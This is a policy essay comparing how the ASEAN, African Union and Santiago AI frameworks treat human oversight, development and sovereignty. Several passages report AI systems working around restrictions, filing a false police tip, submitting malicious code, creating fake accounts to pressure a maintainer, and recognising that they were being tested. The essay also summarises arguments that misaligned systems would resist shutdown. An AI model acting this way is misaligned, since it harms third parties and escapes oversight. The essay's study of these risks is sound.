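# Human Oversight in the ASEAN, African Union and Latin American AI Frameworks

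## The three frameworks and what human oversight means

Governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have each agreed on a regional text on governing artificial intelligence (AI). The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The African Union's text is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean issued the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), or Santiago Declaration, at a summit in Chile. Do these texts put development and sovereignty ahead of keeping AI under human control?

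Individual quotations do not settle much about whether the three frameworks put development ahead of human control, because the documents are of different kinds and "human control" can mean several things that do not always occur together. Lines suggesting that they do are easy to find. The African strategy has the subtitle "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity", ASEAN (2024) described its own Guide as "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies, and the ministers in Santiago called for more investment in AI and for autonomy and independence in their decisions about it. Lines on the other side are about as easy to find. ASEAN made the level of human involvement in decisions one of the Guide's four components, and the Santiago ministers included human supervision in their list of principles for future law.

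### Who adopted the texts, and for whom

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024, at a meeting chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. ASEAN (2024) described it in the meeting's joint media statement as "a practical and implementable tool". The Guide is mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy what ASEAN calls "traditional" AI, roughly the systems that score, predict or classify. It leaves generative AI, which produces text and images, to a later adaptation, and covers only commercial and "non-military or dual-use" applications. Much of the content is for compliance departments, including advice on setting up an internal ethics board, a risk assessment template, and examples from organisations such as the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek. The Guide also has two chapters of recommendations for governments and encourages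 them to consult it when they write policy.

ASEAN's Guide is voluntary by its own terms and replaces no present or future law. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called it a "baseline standard" in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, which overstates its force if "standard" suggests something a company has to meet. The US-ASEAN Business Council, in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, contrasted this voluntary approach with the European Union's AI Act and thought the Guide's effect would depend on how closely member states drew on it. More than two years later, Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, still described adoption and enforcement of ASEAN's guidelines as depending on each state's discretion and capacity.

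The Guide defines ASEAN as having ten members. ASEAN admitted an eleventh, Timor-Leste, on 26 October 2025 (*Forging a New Era*, 2025), so Timor-Leste had no part in endorsing the Guide.

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of Africa's 55 states. Its Executive Council, normally made up of the members' foreign ministers, approved its AI strategy in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy document uses the word "adopted" and the AU's web announcement of 9 August uses "endorsed", but the strategy is a policy document either way. Staff of the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, prepared the strategy with technical support from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

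The Council approved a plan of work with five focus areas (harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation) and fifteen action areas, the first of which is to establish AI governance and regulation at regional and national levels. A "call for action" sets out what each party should do, with no penalty for failing to do it. The Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, lead research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to Africans, and host a yearly conference on AI safety and security. Member states are to draw up national strategies and develop regulation for the safety problems of advanced AI systems. Companies are asked to invest, and "development partners", meaning foreign donors and agencies, are asked to help build African datasets, computing power and skills.

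The Santiago Declaration was the first of the three frameworks and dates from a summit on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's science ministry convened the summit, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF, a Latin American development bank. The declaration does not list its signatories. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on 25 October, lists twenty: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. InvestChile is the Chilean government's investment agency, so it was in a position to know. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) also gives the figure of twenty.

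These twenty governments, unlike the members of ASEAN and the AU, had no standing organisation for the purpose. They agreed to create a working group led by Chile to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI. Their declaration is addressed mostly to the signatories themselves. They described states as best placed to regulate AI, but wrote that companies, universities and civil society share the duty to respect human rights. On law, they agreed only to "iniciar un análisis" (begin an analysis) of whether they need new legal frameworks for AI.

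### What the legal form allows

All three frameworks are non-binding, so they create no legal duties or penalties. Governments in these regions do sign binding agreements, and ASEAN recently did so in a related field. On 14 November 2026, all eleven members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Silvestre (2026), in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*, described as a legally binding framework for e-commerce, digital payments, data flows and cybersecurity. According to Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, the agreement's common rules extend to AI, and it enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

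In its statement on the end of the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI once, as an example of emerging technologies, and described the agreement as, among other things, "a development and integration tool". The agreement is therefore not a binding successor to the Guide. This is weak evidence that ASEAN's governments reserve binding commitments for trade, because a trade agreement would not usually contain rules on supervising AI systems.

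A document's form and length also affect how much it is likely to say about oversight. A guide for companies will naturally explain which employee should check which decision, but it has little reason to discuss how a state avoids dependence on foreign suppliers. A continental plan is likely to assign jobs to ministries and regulators, and may never discuss the employees who check individual decisions. A declaration can reduce a whole principle to three words in a list. ASEAN's Guide runs to more than 80 pages with its annexes and the AU's strategy to more than 60, while the Santiago Declaration takes up four.

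So counting references to oversight would be a poor way to compare the frameworks. If ASEAN had written a full component on human involvement without mentioning switching a system off, the omission would be informative. The same omission in four pages of principles would tell us much less. Still, naming a risk takes only one clause, and the ministers in Santiago included youth unemployment, the emotional skills of teachers and shared computing power in their four pages. When even a short text leaves out a danger, it is fair to suspect that its drafters gave that danger little thought.

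### Five senses of oversight and control

Human oversight generally means that people supervise an AI system and can correct it. The phrase is too broad for testing claims, so four narrower terms help, along with a fifth for the danger that most worries many AI safety researchers. A single case can show how the terms differ.

Suppose a ministry of social affairs pays a monthly benefit to poor households and receives more claims than its staff can read. It rents a screening model from a company abroad. The model scores each claim for how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and the ministry withholds payment when the score is high. In ASEAN's terms, the company is the developer, which designs or produces the system, and the ministry is the deployer, which uses it.

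Decision oversight means that a person reviews or makes the individual decision that an AI system informs. Here, a caseworker decides whether the household gets its money. The caseworker might read every claim, only the claims the model has flagged, or only those where the claimant complains. ASEAN's three levels of human involvement mostly describe degrees of this kind of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person decides; with a human over the loop, a person supervises and can step in; and with a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. Even under the strictest arrangement, a caseworker with two hundred files a day may confirm the score without reading anything, and the record will still show that a human decided.

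Power to stop means that a person can override, switch off or withdraw a running AI system. Suppose the company updates its model overnight, and the next morning the ministry finds that the model has held the payments of an entire district. Caseworkers with decision oversight could clear those files one at a time, but an official with power to stop could suspend the screening that morning. A contractual right to do so is not enough. Because the model runs on the company's servers, the ministry can stop sending it claims but cannot repair it. And if the ministry dismissed most of its caseworkers after buying the system, it would have no way to pay people after switching the model off, even though it has the right to do so.

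Institutional oversight means that a board, regulator or court supervises those who build or use AI. A data protection authority might inspect the ministry's records, or a court might order it to reconsider the rejected claims and explain itself. Such oversight acts on people and organisations, often months after the harm. It can work well in a country where nobody reads the individual files. But it can fail to reach the company, even when it reaches the ministry, if the company has no office or assets in the country.

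National control is a state's ability to decide which AI is used on its territory and on what terms. The government in the example has considerable control if it can insist that the model run on local servers, or change suppliers without interrupting payments. It has little if the company can raise its price or leave and the ministry has no other supplier. This is one meaning of "sovereignty", which political speech mixes with others. When the AU's council approved the strategy, Commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid said that AI should help Africans preserve their identity, languages and cultures, according to DT Next's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost Africa's advancement*. A state could fully control which systems enter its market and still find that none of them works well in its languages.

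A government can have national control of an AI system without human oversight of its decisions, or the reverse. If it built its own model and ran it in its own data centre, it could still let the model reject claims with no person involved. If it rented a model from a foreign firm, careful caseworkers might read every file even though the government depended wholly on that firm. A text that is strong on sovereignty may therefore give claimants no protection.

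Loss of control, finally, is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The screening model poses little of this risk because it only returns a number when the ministry queries it. The risk would become real if the ministry replaced the model with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and let it open cases, alter records and release money. Even then, an agent that made bad payments until an official shut it down would be malfunctioning, and people would lose control of it only if they also could not stop it, as when it works around the ministry's limits and keeps running after officials try to shut it down.

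Loss of control is easy to confuse with ordinary failures of government, such as a ministry being unable to leave its supplier or ignoring its regulator, but in those cases people still direct the AI system. The power to stop a system is more closely related to loss of control, which occurs when nobody can stop the system any longer. Even so, a rule that lets officials switch off a faulty screening tool does not show that its drafters were considering uncontrollable systems, since they may have had only faulty tools in mind.

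These distinctions complicate the opening question. National control is itself a kind of control over AI, exercised by a government. Saying that a text puts sovereignty ahead of human control partly means that it gives more weight to who governs AI than to whether a caseworker reads the file or whether anyone could stop a system that resisted. The claim may be true of a text in one sense of human control and false in another.

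### How well "Global South" fits

Writers often group these texts as the view of the "Global South", a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The label fits imperfectly. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is a founding member of ASEAN (News On AIR, *Timor-Leste Joins ASEAN as 11th Member*, 2025) and did much to shape the Guide. Singapore's minister chaired the meeting that endorsed the Guide, two of its six case studies come from Singaporean government bodies, and the US-ASEAN Business Council traced its risk template to a self-assessment guide from Singapore's data protection regulator. Four of the Santiago signatories (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies.

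Countries within each region also differ widely. The AU's five-year plan has to allow for its members' uneven infrastructure and digital readiness. ASEAN's digital agreement lets countries that are ready go ahead without waiting for the rest. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda and other reporters that this would keep the group from moving at the pace of its slowest member.

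The label does reflect a common complaint about where AI comes from and who makes the rules for it. The African strategy objects that training data usually come from developed countries. The ministers in Santiago warned that developing countries had been absent from global technology governance or badly represented in it, and they did not want their citizens to serve only as suppliers of raw data and cheap annotation. Officials from Singapore and Suriname might both endorse that statement, but their countries have very different means of acting on it.

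## Three views of what these frameworks put first

The main defence of these frameworks also starts from the complaint that other people build AI and write its rules. Defenders agree that the three texts lean towards development and national control, and think this is right for poorer countries. Many AI safety researchers in Africa and Southeast Asia see this as a gap, because a country that builds no advanced AI can still suffer if people lose control of a system abroad. Other writers give reasons to doubt the contrast, finding more oversight in the texts than the most quotable lines suggest and less that is unique to these regions.

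Several people have argued for more than one of these views, and some of them have written together, so it is safer to treat the views as arguments than as rival groups.

### Development and national control first

Some African business and political leaders have briefly stated the view that other problems should come before AI. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and philanthropist, said in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI while the continent lacks common access to electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is much keener on the technology but also puts other worries first: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), an essay on the AI priorities of African governments, quotes both. Neither remark is much of an argument on its own, since a government could connect every village to the grid and still ask who can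 switch off an AI system.

Scholars have a better argument, which starts from harm that has already happened. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) lists several examples. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, in a country where activists distrust the government's human rights record. In 2020, Meta's moderation algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time.

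They also discuss who owns the technology. American and Chinese companies are expanding their cloud services and data centres in Africa, and a 2020 report accused China of taking camera footage from the AU's headquarters, which China denied. Given these concerns and Africa's colonial history, they conclude that the continent has "every historical and policy reason to focus on sovereignty". They define sovereignty as Africa's ability to control its own technology infrastructure and digital ecosystem, which is close to what the previous section called national control.

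Rachel Adams, that paper's second author, sets out a theory of the problem in the book *The New Empire of AI*. According to the University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), Adams presents AI as a continuation of colonial empire. In this account, the old patterns of extraction and dependency persist, and new means of control work through computation and need no territory. When France 24 asked how AI could increase inequality, Adams began with access to work. Adams's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, similarly warned in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* that current conditions may steer AI towards benefiting a few powerful states and private interests.

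Adams was also a lead drafter of the AU's strategy, according to AI4D's profile page *Rachel Adams*. This does not establish who wrote which passages, but at least one person who worked on the text had thought carefully about why it matters who owns AI. Adams worries about the control that companies and powerful states can gain over everyone else, even when their AI systems work exactly as intended.

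Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, addresses AI safety more directly in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), which separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously. Deployment risks arise once an institution puts the system to use. Her examples include credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, an automated welfare system with no route of appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass all its developer's tests and still cause this kind of harm if nobody tested it in the clinic where it is used.

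Orembo adds that the usual safety measures rely on institutions that many countries lack. A transparency report helps if a regulator reads it, a court can act on it and journalists cover it, but it changes nothing if none of that happens.

This argument about human control concerns decision oversight and institutional oversight. The welfare system with no appeal is like the previous section's benefit ministry with its caseworkers removed. Orembo calls worries about systems operating beyond human control "legitimate concerns", but she objects that international safety work measures those risks and leaves the others mostly unmeasured.

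Orembo's article also reports related points that officials made in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. The minister's point is the most important of the three because the owners of that infrastructure largely decide which risks get studied, including loss of control.

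Chinasa Okolo, who has written widely on AI policy in poorer countries, is harder to place. In *AI in the Global South* (2023), Okolo urged governments to invest in local researchers and teach digital skills in schools, and pointed to weak internet and electricity connections as obstacles. These priorities seem to put development first, but Okolo has since co-written work, discussed below, on AI disasters severe enough to kill thousands of people. Investing in skills is compatible with that concern, since a country needs trained people before it can supervise any AI system.

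In Southeast Asia the defence is more about strategy than injustice. Turobov (2025) argues in *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* that a region without a global AI champion has turned governance into a source of geopolitical power. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said at a summit on AI in Africa that African countries need to be clear about what they want to do with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs. AAI*. Both claims are about states, and a state can have a strong negotiating position or a clear plan even if its citizens cannot challenge an automated decision.

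Iluobe and Selvan also dispute an argument from scarcity, which holds that governments short of money for health, schools and infrastructure may treat AI safety as a luxury to spend more on once basic needs are met. They find some merit in this but make two objections. First, disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, so a government that waits is neglecting present harms. Second, the supposed choice between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology firms influence governments' priorities. The first objection works well against a government that neglects every kind of risk, but less well against Orembo, who also wants action on present harms now and could agree with it.

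Some critics think the African texts are not independent enough. According to the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025), who introduced a set of articles on the subject, Jake Effoduh describes African AI governance in *Strategy as Governance* as "normative mimicry", meaning that governments copy norms from abroad and so remain dependent on those who wrote them. Nanjala Nyabola objects to superficial uses of African philosophies such as Ubuntu, but thinks the AU's strategy points in the right direction, at least in its ethical demands. If Effoduh is right, these texts depend too much on foreign norms to be accused of putting sovereignty first.

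The case for putting present harms and dependency first seems persuasive to me as far as it goes. But it doesn't show that the texts had to leave out loss of control, since a framework can cover welfare appeals at length and still include a paragraph on systems that nobody can stop.

### Silence on loss of control as a gap

The ILINA Program, a Nairobi research group on AI safety that Cecil Abungu coordinates, makes the fullest case for including that paragraph. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) starts from misalignment, a technical problem in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a system partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot write down everything they want as a reward, so the system may learn to exploit the gaps. Human raters also sometimes reward the wrong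 behaviour by mistake.

A capable system that has learned a bad goal would have reasons to avoid being shut down, evade attempts to change it and gather resources, since all of these help it reach the goal. Abungu and colleagues think such a system could eventually cause mass deaths, up to human extinction. They call it particularly unjust for a technology that mainly benefits richer countries to cause mass deaths in the Global South.

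Once such a system exists, they expect domestic measures to do little. People can get round a ban on an online service with a virtual private network, as they do even in China, and the data centres that run the system may be outside the country's jurisdiction. Regulators also lack expertise and money. They conclude that these countries need to act while others are still building the technology, and they recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI in particular, national and regional policies that pay special attention to its risks, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. A continental strategy is an obvious place for such commitments.

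Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, dispute the claim that nothing an African or Southeast Asian government writes will change what a company in California builds. They give India, Singapore and Brazil as examples of countries with more influence than people assume. Companies may use data centres in such countries to train advanced models, and they hire workers there to rate model outputs, a standard step in training. Developers in these countries can also modify a freely released model into something riskier. Governments can regulate each of these activities. This gives them leverage, but it is uneven, since few of the countries behind the three texts host large data centres, and it would shrink if companies moved the work elsewhere.

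In 2024 Abungu and colleagues cited an AI agent that ordered a pizza by telephone as a sign of growing autonomy. The incidents of 2026 are more serious and help to explain why people who hold this view call the risk current. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

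In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. In October, Fortune and The Business Times reported that Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a worse case the same month. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less often,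 but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

The incident resembles loss of control in that the models acted against human intentions, but people could still stop them, and Anthropic did cut off internet access. However, people can't stop behavior they haven't noticed, and a false police report went unexplained for two months. The Philadelphia police had not bought the model or agreed to any test. Any ministry in Jakarta or Accra with a public website is in the same position, whether or not it imports AI. This is the best argument against the idea that these risks belong only to the countries that build the systems.

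A second ILINA paper, which Okolo co-wrote, examines the tests meant to catch such dangers. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country five percent of its gross domestic product (GDP). Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe partly by damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In a $100 billion economy, a five percent loss is $5 billion, a national disaster that would not meet the companies' definitions unless it also killed thousands.

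Ireri and colleagues are more cautious about loss of control itself. They concluded that African conditions were less likely to produce their own kinds of misalignment than to expose failures that could occur anywhere. The reason is distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on and may behave unexpectedly. This gives African governments a reason to study the problem and foreign developers a reason to want African tests.

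Researchers on Southeast Asia mostly argue that the region is excluded from AI governance and exposed to AI risks. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argue in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that the region is still left out of critical conversations on AI governance. In BIIA's *Southeast Asia's AI edge lies in reading diverse risks*, Kraprayoon says that AI-related cyber risks may hit ASEAN harder because many of its countries have weaker basic cybersecurity. The Khazanah Research Institute's *Malaysia's Role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* calls for Southeast Asian countries to cooperate on safety while the larger powers race ahead. A National Bureau of Asian Research brief (2025) credits ASEAN's innovation-friendly approach with some success but finds that growing risks now suggest a need for more binding rules. These works ask for more attention to safety in general,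 and none is mainly about systems that resist shutdown. A stronger ASEAN guide on cybersecurity or enforceable rules on ordinary systems would provide much of what they ask for.

The ILINA argument also has weaknesses. The 2023 paper assumes that catastrophe is plausible and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons, so it will not persuade a minister who doubts that premise. Five of the six dangers in the 2024 paper are economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, entrenched authoritarian rule, mass manipulation and cultural subordination, and Adams and Orembo could accept most of these. Their disagreement with ILINA is about the sixth danger, misalignment, and how much of a short text and a small budget it deserves.

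### The contrast as overdrawn

People who doubt that the texts put human control second must draw on several writers, most of whom were making some other point. Their simplest argument is that the texts do provide for oversight. Segun and colleagues treat the AU's strategy as a real commitment to safety, with technical standards among its planned measures, and the ASEAN and Santiago texts have passages on human involvement.

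Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, reads the AU's provisions on technical standards as aimed at keeping terrorists and other hostile people from accessing AI systems. The strategy's drafters also endorsed transparency, but Enwereazu finds little detail on how to put it into practice. Under a heading on the risks of "militarization, abuse and loss of control", Segun and colleagues discuss armed drones, mercenaries and extremist groups that might capture weapons or use open AI tools. In those cases some people take control of AI from others, so words such as "safety" and even "loss of control" can appear in an African text without any reference to a system that escapes all human control.

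The texts also look less distinctive beside those of other regions. Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar in Singapore, finds that ASEAN's guides set voluntary minimum standards that substantially agree with the frameworks of the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). If ASEAN's principles largely match those of richer countries, an omission from the Guide may reflect what such frameworks usually cover more than anything particular to Southeast Asia. Liu's comparison concerns shared principles in general, though, so this explanation still needs checking against what the other texts say about loss of control.

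Yilma and Wodajo make a similar observation about the AU, but they mean it as a criticism. They write that much of its strategy seems to follow the concepts of Western intergovernmental organisations. In March 2024 AU officials and drafters met the OECD for a dialogue meant partly to inform the strategy. The finished text points African governments to the EU's AI Act and to Canadian and British initiatives as emerging best practice, although Canada had not passed its bill and Britain had no such law. Yilma and Wodajo think the drafters did most of the work between April and July 2024, under pressure to have something ready.

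The African Union moved quickly on its AI strategy because the UN was negotiating its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that its members adopted in September 2024. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, told the ministers that the strategy and a companion digital compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the common African position in those talks. Negotiators put their demands first, and in 2024 African governments wanted investment, capacity and a say in decisions. The strategy is therefore good evidence of what they wanted from the UN but weaker evidence of how much they care about supervising AI at home, although the ministers also asked member states to implement it.

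On this view, national control is also a precondition of oversight, because officials cannot really stop a foreign system if their government cannot refuse it, set conditions on it or change supplier. Worldcoin's work in Kenya shows how control and oversight can connect. The company collected biometric data to build a digital identity system. Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska, in an article that Yilma and Wodajo summarise, write that it committed several breaches of Kenya's Data Protection Act. They argue that a state's digital sovereignty draws its authority from the duty to protect people's rights over their own data. They also report trouble with enforcement, including over the deletion of data.

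There are two good objections to making national control the priority. First, states misuse control. In 2022, according to Segun and colleagues, Nigeria asked Twitter for back-end access so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. More national control over platforms would have made that easier and would not have helped the people who wrote the posts. Second, control at the border does not reach far enough. A government can bar a model from its ministries, but it cannot withdraw one that someone runs in another country and that acts over the internet. The Philadelphia police had this problem.

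Liu also warns in the abstract that ASEAN members are dividing over which outside powers to align with on AI and supply chains. That division may split the meaning of "trustworthy". Governance guides use the word for systems that people can inspect and oversee, but in supply-chain politics it refers to where a system comes from. A government that cares mostly about origin could approve an unsupervised model from a friendly country and reject a well-supervised one from a rival.

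### Whether the two aims compete

Saying that these texts put development ahead of control suggests a trade-off between the two. Iluobe and Selvan want more attention to safety but still call the trade-off "largely artificial". Their own data can be used to test roughly whether attention to one comes at the expense of the other.

They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the AU, together with the AU's strategy and thirteen national strategies or policy frameworks, and graded each for its emphasis on development and on safety. All fourteen strategy documents scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high, six, including the AU's, scored medium or medium-high, and the remaining six scored low. A strong emphasis on development evidently does not force a government to neglect safety. The grades cannot rule out a milder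 trade-off, because no document scored lower on development for comparison.

The speeches vary slightly more. Morocco's were the only ones to score below high on development and the only ones to score high on safety. We would expect this pattern if one priority displaced the other, but it appears in only one country, and Morocco's policy documents score high on both. The scores also reflect the judgement of two authors, and a speech at an investment conference will naturally focus on investment.

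Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate safety, which covers present problems such as disinformation and bias, from structural safety, which covers longer-term ones such as concentrated power, weakened human oversight and AI systems with misaligned goals. When African governments discuss safety, they overwhelmingly discuss the proximate kind. A government can therefore score "high" for safety without having dealt with loss of control.

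Iluobe and Selvan also list technological dependency among the topics that receive little attention, although Kenya's strategy does discuss data colonialism and the power of platforms. Dependency is the core of the sovereignty argument. If Iluobe and Selvan are right, African governments put development first and somewhat neglect national control, as they do loss of control over AI. These documents therefore treat development and sovereignty quite differently, though people sometimes speak of the two together.

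The aims compete most plainly for money and staff. A ministry with four AI specialists has less time for welfare software if it assigns them to shutdown tests. But some investments serve both aims. Joanna Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, in Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, call for "sovereign AI safety and security capacity", a phrase that combines the two. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test local models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Orembo wants a regional institute, set up through the AU, that could produce its own evidence about imported systems.

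The overlap has limits. Testing whether a translation tool works in Oromo requires Oromo speakers, while testing whether a model will resist being shut down requires deep access to the model and a lot of computing power. If misalignment is much the same everywhere, as Ireri and colleagues suspect, a laboratory elsewhere could do most of the shutdown testing. An African institute with little money would then have good reason to start with the translation tool.

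In a 2023 ILINA paper, Abungu and colleagues examine two occasions when poorer countries changed international rules by insisting on their own needs. In 2001 these countries won recognition that governments could set aside drug patents to protect public health, and in 2003 countries without their own factories gained the right to import cheaper copies of patented drugs. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India and others insisted that richer countries carry the heavier duties, and the final agreement reflected this. Abungu and colleagues warn that the same countries might support weaker international rules, relax data and labour protections, and make it easier for companies to train unsafe models if they came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development.

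The analogy is only partly convincing. The patent campaign weakened a commercial rule to save lives, so it is an odd precedent for a threat to safety. The climate case is closer, but there poorer countries asked for lighter duties on their own emissions. Few of them train advanced AI, so lighter duties for them alone would do little harm to safety unless companies moved their training to take advantage. Safety would be at risk if these countries also opposed strict rules for the leading companies, in the hope of faster or cheaper products. The AU's strategy takes the opposite position, at least on paper, by calling on member states to regulate the safety of advanced systems.

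Liu finds that the newer national laws and drafts in Southeast Asia, namely Vietnam's AI law, Thailand's draft bill and Malaysia's proposed framework, each combine risk control with state-led efforts to build capability. Singapore pursues similar goals through separate strategies and public investment, without a general AI law. The combined laws and drafts show that legislators do not see the two aims as incompatible, but not how they will divide the money or what they will do when a rule delays a project they want.

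There is also a popular commercial argument that the aims support each other. The Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* presents governance as "a foundation for trust" that helps innovation. That may be true where customers refuse to use systems they do not trust. But Abungu and colleagues cited surveys in 2024 in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. Where the public already trusts AI, a government gains less from reassuring people, so the case for oversight has to rest on the harm it prevents.

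### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, and reading the texts won't settle how much space a danger deserves. But three of the disagreements depend on evidence.

One point of disagreement is what the texts ask for. People who see a gap look for any provision about systems that people cannot stop, while people who think the contrast is overdrawn point to human review, boards and standards. Both could be right about the same text. Settling the question requires checking whether each text's passages on human involvement provide for decision oversight, power to stop or institutional oversight, and whether any of them addresses loss of control. Adams's and Orembo's arguments would hold either way, but the claim that ASEAN, the AU and the Santiago governments passed over human control would fail if the texts contained many provisions for it.

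Another question is whether these texts differ from comparable ones elsewhere. Liu, and Yilma and Wodajo, give reasons to expect broad similarity. If the OECD's principles or the European texts cover loss of control just as thinly, this cannot be a mark of Southern priorities. If they cover it much more fully, the drafters borrowed selectively, and it becomes reasonable to ask why they left that part out. The declarations the same governments have signed at international summits are also relevant, because a government may state its concerns about advanced AI there and keep its regional text for development.

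The last disagreement is over whether a state can oversee AI systems it does not make. Orembo's programme depends on governments being able to test and correct imported systems at the point of use. Abungu and colleagues think domestic measures will have limited effect on highly capable AI, so they want governments to press the developers now. Anyone who counts national control as a form of human control needs it to work in practice, including against a supplier with no office in the country. A government that cannot test or withdraw a foreign model gains little protection from any of these texts, whatever their priorities.

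## Human involvement in the ASEAN guides

ASEAN's 2024 Guide contains a procedure for deciding how closely people should watch an AI system. The procedure deals almost entirely with decision oversight. The provisions closest to a power to stop a system are in the chapter on principles. ASEAN addressed the possibility of AI escaping human control in a 2025 supplement on generative AI.

### From commercial objective to risk tier

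ASEAN presents the procedure as a way for deployers to set their risk appetite. A deployer starts with its commercial objective, such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or a new feature for customers. It checks that the objective is compatible with the Guide's seven principles, then weighs it against the risks, guided by its corporate values.

To assess the risks, the deployer asks how severe the harm could be, how many people the system could affect and how likely the harm is. It then places the system on a grid that rates the probability and severity of harm as low or high. ASEAN leaves the exact definition of harm to each sector but suggests considering effects on people's lives and livelihoods, damage to the integrity of markets, breaches of privacy, and how lasting or reversible the harm would be. Harm from a system that helps doctors diagnose patients should more readily count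 as severe than harm from one that recommends products on a shopping site.

ASEAN's matrix of severity and probability has no separate axis for the number of people affected, though that number can change how much human involvement a system needs. ASEAN's example is a tool that recommends stocks. One investor who follows bad advice loses some money, but if many follow the same advice at once, they can make the whole market more volatile. A deployer has to account for this in its estimate of severity or probability.

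The grid sorts systems into three risk tiers. Minimal-risk systems, where both the severity and probability of harm are low, may run with little human intervention as long as the deployer is open about using them. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. People should control high-risk systems closely enough to prevent them from making dangerous decisions independently.

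The tiers do not fit the grid well. ASEAN defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. Read literally, that covers three of the grid's four cells, and minimal risk covers the fourth, which leaves none for medium risk. Deployers will presumably use their judgement about the cells where only one of the two is high, but the definition gives them little guidance.

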